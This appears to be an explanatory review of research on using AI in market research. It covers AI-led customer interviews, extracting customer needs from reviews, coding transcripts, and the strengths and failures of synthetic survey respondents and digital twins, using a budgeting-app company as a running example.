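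The comparison with human interviewers matters more to a user researcher. Geiecke and Jaravel first had sociology doctoral students grade 20 AI interviews on a scale where 3 meant an average human expert using text chat and 5 meant the best. The average was 2.95, and no interview got a 5. In mid-2025 they added interviews by four human experts, all doctoral students or recent graduates. Eight other doctoral students graded the transcripts without being told who or what had conducted each interview.

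| Interviewer | Grade against experts using text chat | Grade against experts in person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades, so chance could explain the AI's lead over people in text chat and the small differences between AI voice interviews and human face-to-face interviews. The graders also read transcripts instead of listening to recordings, so an interviewer who put a nervous person at ease or waited at the right moment would get credit only if it changed what the person said.

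*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, October 2026) is the newest direct comparison of human and AI interviewers. The researchers randomly assigned university students to a typed interview with either a person or an AI, about times when they had needed help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but weren't experts. The AI was OpenHermes 2.5, a model small enough to run on the researchers' own computer, so the results probably understate what a leading model could do.

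The median interview lasted about 28 minutes, whether the AI or a person conducted it. The AI asked 31 questions on average and the people asked 14, mainly because a person took 39 seconds to read an answer and type the next question, while the AI took 3. Students wrote 65 per cent more in total to the AI. Their individual answers to it were shorter, at 112 characters against 150, though this difference could be chance. Coders rated how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, with averages of 3.6 for the AI and 3.8 for the people. Because the study had only 41 students, the people's true lead could be as much as about 0.7 points, which would be a large difference.

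These figures also exclude the first day's four AI interviews. The AI repeated questions, and in one interview it wrote long passages unrelated to the subject, so Guven and colleagues discarded all four and repaired the system before continuing. They still recommend expert human interviewers wherever a project can afford them.

In a much larger experiment on hiring, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), 70,000 job applicants were randomly assigned to a human recruiter, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions, and the AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers. The part of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) adds that the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring. These results may not carry over to user interviews, because a recruiter knows beforehand roughly what a good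 answer contains and an applicant has good reason to give it, while a couple talking about their budget may have reasons to hold back.

### Drop-out and preferences

Most people don't seem to mind being interviewed by AI, though Gilad predicted it would annoy them. In Chopra and Haaland's study, 53.2 per cent preferred an AI interviewer and 21.0 per cent preferred a human. In Geiecke and Jaravel's, 43 per cent preferred the AI, 19 per cent preferred a human, and the rest were indifferent. Of the job applicants who had a choice, 78 per cent picked the AI. People liked being able to speak without feeling judged. Those who disliked the AI called it repetitive or too fast, and one said it "felt like an interrogation".

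Most of these preferences come from people who had just finished an AI interview, so they leave out anyone who refused or gave up. Over 95 per cent of Chopra and Haaland's participants finished, but the researchers had first screened out people who wouldn't write a proper answer about daylight saving time. Wuttke and colleagues interviewed 571 people in Germany about migration, by voice, by chat or by whichever of the two the person chose. Those who finished rated the interview at least as highly as an ordinary survey, but the share who finished varied with the type of interview. In the student experiment, five of the 20 people with an AI interviewer used a button to skip questions, and none of the 21 with a human did. Those five may have felt less rude skipping an AI's questions, or they may have been tired of being asked.

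High satisfaction ratings also don't show that an interview was good. Of Anthropic's participants, 97.6 per cent rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, but a pleasant conversation can still miss what matters. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) states that its own questionnaire supports claims about comfort and convenience, but not about the depth or accuracy of the answers.

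The budgeting company has reasons to use either a human or an AI interviewer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of research on AI voice interviewers, recommends them for sensitive subjects such as money, where people may give a human the answer that makes them look good. It also recommends them where follow-up questions and emotion are not central, but both are central when couples talk about what they hide from each other. The company could sensibly have a researcher interview the first dozen couples and rewrite the interview guide, then have the AI interview a few hundred more.

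### From a customer's words to a need

A customer need is a short statement of the benefit a customer wants, worded so that it doesn't tie the company to one way of providing it. Suppose a subscriber leaves this review of the budgeting app: "My husband saw his watch in our transactions two days before his birthday. Please add a button to hide things."

The user asked for a button, but the need is something like "able to keep a gift secret until I give it". A button would meet that need, but so would private categories, or a delay before one partner's purchases appear on the other's phone. The delay would also help someone who forgot to press the button. As a statement of the need, "more privacy" would be too vague to design for, and "able to hide a watch for two days" would be too narrow.

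Customers seldom state their needs this way, so for over thirty years professional analysts have worked them out from interviews and, more recently, reviews. Timoshenko, Mao and Hauser (2025), in *Transforming the Voice of the Customer*, tested whether a language model could do this work. A market research firm gave them 1,549 examples from past projects on ten kinds of product, including hearing aids and snow-removal equipment. Each example paired something a customer had said or written with the need an analyst had drawn from it.

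They used these examples to fine-tune Vicuna 13B, an openly available model. Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a model's internal numbers to make its output on one task more like the examples. The researchers also included 47 sentences that contained no need, such as "I tested it and it worked really well", and paired each with an empty pair of brackets as the correct output. The model overlooked real needs when there were too many of these sentences and made up needs when there were too few.

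The main test used reviews of wood stain, a product that wasn't in the training examples. Three analysts from the same firm, who had not worked on the original wood-stain project, judged 150 review sentences. Under each sentence they saw three statements in random order, one from a professional analyst, one from the model before fine-tuning and one from the model after it. They didn't know which was which. These are the majority verdicts for the 90 sentences from which the original analysts had drawn a need:

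| The statement... | Analyst | Model before fine-tuning | Model after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is a customer need | 81% | 33% | 92% |
| has enough detail | 94% | 73% | 89% |
| follows from what the customer wrote | 91% | 90% | 98% |

The fine-tuned model did slightly better than the analysts on the first and third questions, and did not differ significantly from them on the second. It also did at least as well in another test, on toothbrushes and toothpaste. The original model typically erred by summarising the topic. From one review, the analyst wrote "Able to see what surface areas I have already covered", and the original model wrote "Easy to see coverage".

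The judges came from the firm whose examples had trained the model, so the test partly measures how well the model learned the firm's style. It doesn't measure whether a wood stain designed around the model's list would sell better. The poor score before fine-tuning is also probably out of date. Vicuna is a 2023 model, and although the needs it listed looked similar to GPT-4o's in early trials, a late-2026 model with careful instructions might do much better. The finding that the task requires little seems likely to last. About 600 examples were enough, and a fine-tuned model with around a twentieth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did about as well, according to software that the researchers had trained to imitate the judges.

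### Invented needs and missed ones

In Timoshenko and colleagues' study, the judges decided that the need the fine-tuned model identified did not follow from the review in about two of the 90 cases, compared with about eight for the analysts. *Computational KJ-Ho* (2026), a paper on a rival method, slightly overstates this result by calling it free of observed hallucinations, meaning invented content.

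The model did worse on 30 sentences that the original analysts had dismissed as uninformative. The judges thought 26 of the needs it identified followed from the text and four did not. Timoshenko and colleagues take the 26 as needs the analysts had overlooked, and many may be. But their other experiments suggest the model will find a need in almost anything. When they gave it the last line of *A Tale of Two Cities*, in which a man about to be guillotined says he is going to a far better rest, it returned the customer need "a better rest".

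Missed needs are harder to count, because nobody has a complete list. Timoshenko and colleagues merged the analysts' wood-stain needs with the model's and removed duplicates, which left 117. The model had found about 85 per cent of these and the analysts about 49 per cent. The analysts had missed one of the eight broad groups altogether, the wish for products that make wood easier to maintain. Most of the model's advantage may come from reading more, since it read all 14,341 sentences while the analysts worked from 1,000 that software had selected to save them time.

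A project for the Product Development and Management Association, a professional body, is a better test because the analysts and the model worked from the same 20 interviews. The merged list had 143 needs. The model found 80 per cent of them, including at least one in every broad group, and missed about 29. The association and the research firm thought the model was better than the analysts at finding niche needs. The firm judged that the needs it missed were close to others on the list and made little difference to its advice, but the firm now uses the model in its work, so it may not be impartial.

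### Coding transcripts

Researchers who want to know how common a theme is usually code their transcripts, or label each one with the themes it contains. Geiecke and Jaravel have a model do this for one transcript and one theme at a time. The model answers yes or no and gives a one-sentence reason, which made its labels agree better with people's. The correlation between the model's labels and a human coder's was 84 per cent of the correlation between two human coders' labels.

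The 84 per cent is a ratio of correlations, not the share of labels that were right. If two people's labels had a correlation of 0.70, for example, the model's correlation with theirs would be about 0.59. The human coder also isn't always right when the model disagrees. Guven and colleagues had two people rate how specific each answer was, and the two raters chose the same score only 53 per cent of the time.

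Yes-or-no coding finds only the themes on the list, so it misses a rare theme unless someone has already listed it. Chopra and Haaland drew up their list by reading 50 interviews closely, consulting earlier research and asking a model for suggestions from summaries of most of the interviews. They then had GPT-4 code the summaries instead of the full transcripts. A summary could easily omit something odd that one person in 395 mentioned in the middle of a long answer, and no later step would recover it. DeTAILS, a program that *Computational KJ-Ho* reviews, keeps the researcher more involved by passing the list of codes back and forth between researcher and model.

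Agreement scores also don't measure whether quotations are accurate. A model could label a transcript correctly and still tidy up a customer's sentence, join two remarks together or make one up. Software can catch these errors in seconds by searching the transcript for the exact words. Someone still has to read each quotation in context, because an exact quotation can mislead. If a customer says "I'd pay for that, I suppose, if it stopped him going on about it", quoting only "I'd pay for that" is accurate but gives poor evidence of demand.

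### Whom to ask, what to watch and when to change the question

In all these studies, people chose the participants, and that choice can strongly affect which needs the interviews uncover. In the association's project, the firm interviewed potential members as well as current ones. It learned that long-standing members knew one another and spoke in acronyms, which made newcomers feel like outsiders, and that potential members wanted language they could understand. Veterans who enjoy the acronyms would be unlikely to bring this up, however skilful the interviewer. The budgeting company could miss similar problems if it interviewed only the couples who write to customer support, because it would leave out everyone who has cancelled and every partner who refused to install the app.

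The interviewer can also affect who takes part. Jabarian and Henkel found that applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI interviewer. A company that lets its customers choose between an AI and a human may therefore hear from different kinds of people in each group, and should compare the groups before combining their answers.

People also describe their own behaviour inaccurately. In Anthropic's interviews, 65 per cent of professionals said they mainly used AI to work alongside them, and 35 per cent said they mainly handed tasks over to it. In Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude, the figures were 47 and 49 per cent. The two samples contained different people, and some may edit Claude's work after the chat ends, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone was wrong. But it is a good reason to check interviews against records. AI can help with this when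 behaviour leaves a record, as it does inside an app. It can't observe a couple working out the month's bills on the back of an envelope unless somebody visits them or asks them to film it. One microbiologist told Anthropic's interviewer that an experiment depends on noticing the exact colour of the cells, which "have to be seen to be understood".

But what people say is often informative. Chopra and Haaland went back to 266 of their participants about nine months later and offered them real choices, such as whether to pay for a course on investing. They report that the earlier interviews helped predict economic behaviour.

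The last difficulty is noticing that the question was wrong. Suppose a woman asks for a shared account, then mentions that her husband never opens the electricity bill. She may need to know that the bills are paid, without wanting to see his other spending. A good researcher would set aside the interview guide and ask about the bills. The AI interviewers in these studies have instructions that discourage this. Geiecke and Jaravel's model has to steer unrelated talk back to the subject, and Guven and colleagues deliberately limited theirs to follow-ups on questions the researchers had written. These limits make sense because a chatbot that strays from the subject can waste hundreds of interviews before anyone checks. But they can also stop it from pursuing a remark that seems unrelated, which is sometimes the most useful one in the transcript.

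A model can also look for surprises after the interviews. Geiecke and Jaravel gave one the summaries of 68 interviews about education and careers and asked for the main themes and anything surprising. The themes it listed, such as personal interests, family influence and money, were predictable, and the surprises were hardly less so. One was that unexpected events can change a career. In Chopra and Haaland's project, the researchers found something more interesting when they read the transcripts themselves. Many interviewees thought owning shares meant researching companies and watching prices for hours each week. The researchers later surveyed 1,000 people to see how common this belief was. A current model might well have spotted it, but these studies don't test that.

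Supporters of AI interviews can reply that many shallow interviews may be worth more than a few deep ones. Suppose 5 per cent of couples have a certain need, and a skilled researcher always draws it out. If she interviews 12 couples separately, she has a 46 per cent chance of finding the need (1 − 0.95¹²). An AI that draws it out only half the time has a more than 99 per cent chance of finding it in 200 interviews. Larger samples also show which themes go together. When Chopra and Haaland repeatedly drew 20 interviews at random from their 395, the small samples often differed from the full set in which reasons people mentioned together.

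The reply works when the AI misses needs at random. If customers will mention hidden purchases only to someone they trust, or if the interview guide never raises the subject, the chance of hearing about them in any one interview may be close to zero, and 200 interviews won't help much. Timoshenko and colleagues report that how often customers mention a need is at best a weak guide to its importance, and that their model can't yet rank needs by priority.

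## Replacing survey respondents with language models

Interviews might show the budgeting company that some couples want to hide purchases from each other, but it needs a survey to estimate how many. Surveys take time and money, so some firms now survey synthetic respondents instead. These are language models that answer as someone with a given profile would, such as a 34-year-old woman in Ohio who rents a flat with her partner. In the best test so far, synthetic respondents ranked similar products in a familiar category nearly as well as a second group of real people would have. They have done much worse at predicting how a particular person will answer, which customers resemble each other, and how a change in price will affect demand.

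### Why firms want them, and why simple ratings fail

Bain's *Synthetic Customers Earn Their Stripes* attributes demand for synthetic customers to concerns about speed, cost and risk. US Bank has tested messages on synthetic audiences before launching campaigns, and the retailer Target has done the same with promotions before trying them on its website. These examples are good evidence that large firms use the method, but they only weakly support the claim that it works, because Bain is a consultancy that advises companies on using AI. Investors put $100 million into Simile, a start-up that simulates human behaviour, in February 2026, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026).

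A common use is the concept test, in which people read a description of a possible product and rate how likely they are to buy it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The simplest way to automate this is to describe a person to the model, show it the product and ask for a rating. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal et al., 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while most real people answered 4 or 5.

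Maier and colleagues describe the 3 as a "safe" answer. A model that has to answer for a respondent with a single number tends to pick the one least likely to be badly wrong, which will be much the same for each respondent. Telling the models to use the top of the scale made the spread of ratings look more human but made the ranking of the products worse.

### Semantic similarity rating

Maier and colleagues' solution, semantic similarity rating, lets the model answer in words and works out the number afterwards.

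1. The prompt describes a person by age, income and so on, shows the product, and asks how likely that person is to buy it. The model writes a short answer, such as "I'd probably try it, though we already have a spreadsheet."
2. A second model turns the answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings.
3. Software compares this embedding with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each point on the scale. The statement for 1 says that a purchase is unlikely, and the statement for 5 says that it is likely.
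4. The software converts the five similarities into a probability for each rating.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, *a* and *b*:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of each number in one list multiplied by the matching number in the other. If each list is treated as an arrow in space, the bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0.

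In practice all five similarities come out close together, because "I'd buy it" and "I wouldn't buy it" are both short sentences about buying something. The method therefore subtracts the lowest similarity from each of them before turning them into probabilities:

probability of a rating = (its similarity − lowest similarity) / (sum of all five such differences)

Suppose the answer about the spreadsheet gives these similarities:

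| Rating | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 20% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 30% |

The average rating is 3.9. Without the subtraction, every rating would have a probability of about 20 per cent and the average would be close to 3 whatever the model had written. The drawback is that the subtraction always gives one rating a probability of zero. Maier and colleagues reduce this effect by repeating the calculation with six sets of reference statements and averaging the results. They then average over all the synthetic respondents to get a distribution for the whole survey.

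The spread of ratings in the table comes from a single answer. If 300 synthetic respondents all wrote the same sentence about a spreadsheet, the survey would still show 10 per cent of them choosing 2 and 30 per cent choosing 5. A realistic spread is therefore poor evidence that the synthetic respondents disagree with one another as real people do.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) checked the conversion separately, on 69 test cases from eight subject areas. Semantic similarity rating gave exactly the right rating in 65 to 77 per cent of cases. Language models that read the text and chose a number did better, at 83 and 87 per cent. In a separate experiment, however, such ratings varied only about a quarter as much as those from semantic similarity rating. The wording of the reference statements mattered most, with natural phrasing 29 percentage points more accurate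 than formal phrasing.

### The test on 57 surveys

Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 earlier surveys about ideas for personal-care products, with 9,300 American respondents in total. They made a synthetic copy of each respondent from demographic details, showed it the same product picture the respondent had seen, and compared the results.

The first measure, correlation attainment, concerns ranking. The 57 products had very similar average ratings, all around 4.0, so even two groups of real people wouldn't rank them identically. To find out how well two groups would agree, Maier and colleagues split each survey's respondents in half at random, 2,000 times over, and correlated the two halves' average ratings. This gave a correlation of roughly 0.8. The synthetic averages had a correlation of 0.72 with the real ones, or about 90 per cent as much. That is the "90 per cent of human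 test–retest reliability" in the paper's abstract. It doesn't mean that 90 per cent of the answers were right. (Nor is 100 per cent a strict limit, since half of a real survey is itself a noisy guide to what everyone thinks.)

The second measure compares the spread of real and synthetic ratings. For each point on the scale, it finds the gap between the share of real respondents and the share of synthetic respondents who chose that rating or a lower one. The similarity score is 1 minus the largest gap. If 30 per cent of real people answered 3 or lower and every synthetic respondent answered 3, the largest gap would be 70 percentage points and the similarity would be 0.30.

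| Method | GPT-4o: attainment | GPT-4o: similarity | Gemini: attainment | Gemini: similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for a number | 82% | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Write an answer, then have the model rate it | 85% | 0.72 | 92% | 0.59 |
| Semantic similarity rating | 90% | 0.88 | 91% | 0.80 |

The abstract reports a similarity above 0.85, which is true of GPT-4o but not of Gemini. The table also shows that the method's main benefit is a realistic spread of responses. Its advantage in ranking is less certain, because when GPT-4o saw only a text description of each product, asking it directly for a number gave an attainment of 90 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for semantic similarity rating.

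A realistic spread of answers can also be nearly useless to a company. When Maier and colleagues left the demographic details out of Gemini's prompts, similarity rose from 0.80 to 0.91, but attainment fell from 91 to 16 per cent. Gemini's answers were favourable for almost every product, as real respondents' were, but they hardly distinguished between the products.

The ranking result is still impressive. A conventional statistical model, trained on half of the surveys with details of the respondents and products, reached only 65 per cent attainment on the other half. GPT-4o reached 88 per cent on the same task without any training on the surveys, so it must have used information in the product descriptions beyond the price tier and product type.

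But Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method might do worse on others. They work for Colgate-Palmolive, which makes personal-care products, and PyMC Labs, a data consultancy, and both companies could benefit from a good result. They also compare the models' stated intentions with those of human respondents, and people often don't buy what they say they will.

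### Reasons that repeat the sales pitch

Maier and colleagues suggest that companies could also learn from the synthetic respondents' explanations, which are longer and more detailed than the comments people leave in surveys. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, tested whether such explanations match real people's reasons. They asked 94 Indian women to rate three sunscreen ideas (a herbal product, a dermatologist's product and an expensive Korean import) and explain their ratings.

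Pandey and Jajoo sorted the women's reasons into seven groups, such as price and trust in the evidence, and trained a statistical model to predict purchase ratings from them. They then replaced the women's reasons with a language model's guesses. On 30 difficult cases, the predictions were off by an average of 1.28 points with the real reasons, 1.76 with no reasons, and 2.28 with the guessed ones.

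The guesses often repeated the advertising. For example, one woman doubted that plant ingredients would protect her skin, while a model might list the natural ingredients as a reason to buy. A marketing team that read the model's explanations would conclude that it should say more about ingredients such as turmeric. This was a small study by employees of a start-up, who deliberately chose hard cases, but a model can easily make this mistake when the product description is the most detailed part of its prompt.

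### Predicting one person

A digital twin is a synthetic respondent built from one real person's earlier answers. If twins worked well, the budgeting company could survey its subscribers once and ask their twins any later questions. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, background, reasoning and finances. They invited these people back for 19 new studies and had GPT-4.1, acting as each person's twin, answer the same questions.

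Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.20, so the twins' answers accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues also measured how close each answer was, with 1 as a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for the same model given only 14 demographic facts about each person, 0.734 for the model given no information about them, and 0.629 for random answers. The hundreds of extra answers somewhat improved the model's ability to rank people by their ratings, but barely improved its predictions of the ratings themselves.

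An earlier study of about 1,000 people reported a much better result. Its twins, built from two-hour interviews, predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as people repeated their own answers. It also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated it across people for each question. For example, nearly every user of a budgeting app cares more about security than about colour themes. A twin that reflects this will have a high correlation across questions, even if it can't predict which users want shared accounts.

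The twins' averages also differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about the error expected from asking ten randomly chosen people. The team tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

Some of the errors matter for product decisions. The twins answered factual questions almost perfectly, unlike the people they represented. They also failed to reproduce the compromise effect, in which adding a more extreme option makes people favour the one in the middle. A company that used twins to decide whether to offer two price plans or three could therefore miss the main reason for offering a third.

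*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) offers an explanation of why averages can look reasonable when individual answers don't. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini descriptions of 14,000 real people from a European survey and asked the models 15 questions about those people's attitudes. The facts in the descriptions accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in the real answers. In the models' answers, the same facts produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation. The models answered as a typical person with each description would, and did so much more consistently than real people do.

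Suppose that one in five renters in their thirties would pay $60 a year for shared accounts and the rest would pay nothing. A model answering as a hundred such renters may report that nearly all of them are mildly interested. The average rating could be right, but the company would learn nothing about the twenty who would pay. Asking the model again doesn't help much, because its answers barely change. Suchecki and Florès found that a model's repeated answers to the same description varied only 12 per cent as much as the answers of people who fit that description.

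Their figures also suggest a limit that better models won't remove. If a description accounts for 19 per cent of the variation in people's answers, even a perfect guess at the typical answer for each description would have a correlation of only about 0.44 (the square root of 0.19) with what people said. The two models reached 0.28 and 0.26, so they could improve, but to get far beyond 0.44 a model would need to know more about each person.

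### Segments and subgroups

Market researchers often want to know which opinions go together, so that they can divide customers into segments. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared answers from 28 language models with those in the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, on 52 questions about attitudes. The models' answers were much more tightly linked than people's, so a synthetic person's view on one subject predicted their views on others better than a real person's would. The models also missed smaller patterns that cut across the main division in opinion.

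The equivalent mistake for the budgeting company would be to treat privacy and sharing as opposites. A model might produce some couples who want to see everything and others who want separate finances, but miss the couples the company is designing for, who want a joint budget with a few secrets. Fine-tuning may not fix this. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work in which neither detailed descriptions nor fine-tuning reproduced the links between answers in the World Values Survey.

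In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether answers predicted by language models produce the same segments as real answers. They gave three models, including GPT-5.4, information from before 2023 about members of a Dutch survey panel and had the models predict those members' later answers. They then grouped the members by their real answers, grouped them again in the same way by the predicted answers, and compared the two sets of groups. On the score they used, 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more overlap than chance. On the panel's regular questions, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and method scored 0.011 or less, and the best scored 0.133.

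The evidence about demographic subgroups is more mixed. Jia and colleagues found similar accuracy across gender, age and type of household. However, Maier and colleagues couldn't consistently reproduce differences by gender, region or ethnicity, and warn against relying on subgroup results. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that adding personal details to the prompt gave no clear overall improvement on American values questions and distorted the answers of under-represented groups. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites an early study of voting in which the correlation with real answers was at least 0.90 overall but only about 0.02 for political independents. An overall score can hide a failure like that, especially if the group is small.

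### Changing the price

To set a price, a company needs to know what would happen if it changed the price and nothing else. Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that companies can't learn this from the usual kind of prompt. In a November 2025 revision, they asked GPT-4o-mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the normal level. They put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. People's purchases fell as prices rose, but the model's simulated purchases first rose and then fell.

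Gui and Toubia traced the problem to details that the prompt left out. When they raised the price of a product, the model also inferred that rival products cost more, that the shopper had paid more last time, and that the product would stay fresh for longer. The experiment therefore couldn't isolate the effect of price, although the inferences were sensible, since a high price often does mean an expensive shop or a fresher product. If the budgeting company asks about a plan at $40 and then at $80, the answer at $80 may also reflect a better app or a richer couple.

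Specifying the missing details can introduce another error. When Gui and Toubia stated the price of a rival drink, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost the same or less and never when it cost more, whereas real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. Telling the model about the experiment, including that the price was random and that the customer didn't know this, worked better and cut the average error in the share of people buying from 53 to 40 percentage points. Also fine-tuning the model on real answers about other kinds of products reduced the error to 11 points. That might be good enough for a rough forecast, but it requires surveying real people first.

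The same difficulty affects conjoint studies, a standard way to find out what a feature is worth. A conjoint study shows people several versions of a product with different features and prices and asks which they would choose. Software then estimates how much each feature and each extra dollar affects the choice:

value of a feature = effect of the feature / effect of one dollar

If shared accounts add 0.6 to a plan's appeal and each dollar of price subtracts 0.05, the feature is worth $12. If a synthetic panel is half as sensitive to price as real customers, it will put the value at $24, even if it estimates the feature's appeal correctly.

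Tigre and Souto describe work on laptops by Brand and colleagues, in which GPT-3.5 valued storage and memory at 64 to 90 per cent of what people would pay but overestimated the value of a built-in projector about threefold. GPT-4o's estimates for the projector were close to people's. Better models may fix many such errors, but a company with a new feature can't tell beforehand whether a model will value that feature accurately.

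*Large Language Models for Market Research* tested a way to combine answers from people with answers from a language model in a conjoint study of COVID-19 vaccines. Combining them reduced the data and cost needed by 24.9 to 79.8 per cent. Replacing people with the model saved nothing, because the model's answers were biased.

A simple version of such a correction works like this:

corrected share = synthetic share + (human share − synthetic share, among the people asked)

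Suppose a synthetic panel predicts that 45 per cent of all subscribers will want shared accounts. The company asks 300 real subscribers, and 20 per cent say yes, but the synthetic panel had predicted 35 per cent for those same people. That prediction was 15 points too high, so the company lowers its estimate for all subscribers from 45 to 30 per cent.

This assumes that the model is wrong by about the same amount for everyone else. According to Tigre and Souto, one such correction reduced the error for white respondents by 45 per cent but increased it for women by 59 per cent. It also assumes that the people who reply are like those who don't. When Tigre and Souto simulated surveys in which people's opinions affected whether they replied, their own more elaborate correction gave ranges that almost never contained the true answer.

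### Comparisons with real purchases

Few studies have compared synthetic consumers' answers with real purchases. In Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans*, Adriana Rocha describes a test that used two years of grocery purchases by 2,500 American households. Rocha summarised each household's purchases in 39 measures, such as how often it shopped and how much it bought. Her team then asked six language models how the households would behave in 22 shopping situations.

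The models were best at predicting price sensitivity, moderately good at lifestyle habits such as buying organic food, and worst at basket size, trip frequency and the chance of switching shops. Rocha suggests that models can act out a trait that has a story attached, such as being a bargain hunter, but have no story to draw on when a household simply spends $47 a trip. Adding personality scores to the purchase data made the predictions worse for every model. A description of someone as open to new experiences could outweigh records showing that the household always bought the same brand.

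Rocha concludes that synthetic consumers can help with early tests of products and messages but can't yet forecast sales. She has founded two firms in this field, which makes her report of this limit somewhat more credible. But the article gives no accuracy figures for the grocery test and offers the full paper only on request. Her team also seems to have inferred some of the answers it counts as correct. For example, when the shop rearranges its shelves, the models' answers are compared with the reaction suggested by the household's records.

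*Seeing Like a Shopper* (Kim, Baek and Lee, 2026) reports a more detailed test on households from the same grocery records. Its synthetic shoppers were small models from late 2026, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, which were given pictures of shelves. The study described each household using its first 39 weeks of purchases, then compared the synthetic shopping with what the household bought in the next 14 weeks. On average, a type of product in a synthetic basket appeared in 29.1 per cent of the household's later trips, compared with 28.8 per cent for a basket copied from one of the household's own earlier trips. A supermarket with loyalty-card records would therefore have gained almost nothing on this measure by using a language model.

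The models were more useful when they had less data. Given only a description of each household and the average purchases of its age group, they predicted differences between groups better than a statistical model trained on 383 other households. Their predictions had correlations of 0.30 and 0.25 with the real differences in two tests, against 0.13 for the statistical model. The synthetic shoppers' responses to prices also fell within the range found in studies of real shoppers, unlike GPT-4o-mini's in Gui and Toubia's experiment. Showing the models the whole shelf, with rival products and their prices, may have removed some of the ambiguity.

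Kim and colleagues also found an error that nobody would expect from a human shopper. When the products on a shelf had letters as labels, the models were biased towards the letter A, in the worst case multiplying its odds of being chosen by 8.8. They were also biased towards products near the top of the picture. A company that labelled its new package A in a test could easily mistake the label bias for evidence that the package works. Kim and colleagues could estimate the bias and remove most of it, but only because they had shown the same products in different positions with different labels. Two of the three researchers work for the company Intellicia. Their simulated store stocked only the 30 best-selling types of product.

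### New products and unfamiliar questions

Surveys are most useful to a company when nobody knows the answer yet, and models seem to do worst on such questions. Morris and Leff (2025), in *Synthetic Sampling Report for Market Research*, asked 1,519 Americans about coffee and gave GPT-5 the same questions, along with each person's demographic details. GPT-5's percentages differed from the real ones by 19.8 points on average. Of the real respondents, 17 per cent said they never drank coffee, but none of the synthetic respondents did.

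The survey also described six imaginary autumn drinks, and respondents chose the one they would most like to buy. Among real respondents, four of the drinks each got between 18 and 21 per cent. In the synthetic survey, 66 per cent chose a pumpkin latte with toasted marshmallow. One would expect this if the model gives each person the most typical answer, because a slight preference then becomes a large majority. Adding each person's coffee habits to the prompt reduced the average error on this question from 18 to 11 points.

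Morris and Leff wrote the report for Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and would lose business if synthetic ones worked. They also made the model choose one of the listed answers, an approach that Maier and colleagues had found to work badly. But their earlier results on politics were similar. Tigre and Souto report that the synthetic answers came within about 4 points on one often-polled question, but were off by 9.8 to 18.2 points on new questions about immigration. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* suggests that models do well on opinions of Donald Trump because pollsters have published thousands of results for them to learn from. People have also written a great deal online about toothpaste, and Maier and colleagues, who would benefit if synthetic surveys worked, agree that their method depends on how much the model has read about a type of product.

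The size of an effect is also harder to predict than its direction. Gui and Toubia cite a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 American experiments, in which GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85 but were consistently too large. A company could use such predictions to choose which of several messages to test first, but not to calculate whether the best one would pay for itself.

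### Screening ideas before asking people

The best-supported use is to rank many similar ideas and then ask real people about the most promising ones. Rocha suggests testing 100 ideas on synthetic consumers, testing 10 of those on real ones, and launching three. If synthetic and real ratings of 100 new ideas had a correlation of 0.72, as in the personal-care surveys, and both followed a bell curve, the idea that real people liked most would be in the synthetic top 10 about 75% of the time. With a correlation of 0.4, which GPT-4o achieved without demographic details, it would be there less than 40% of the time. Choosing 10 ideas at random would include it 10% of the time.

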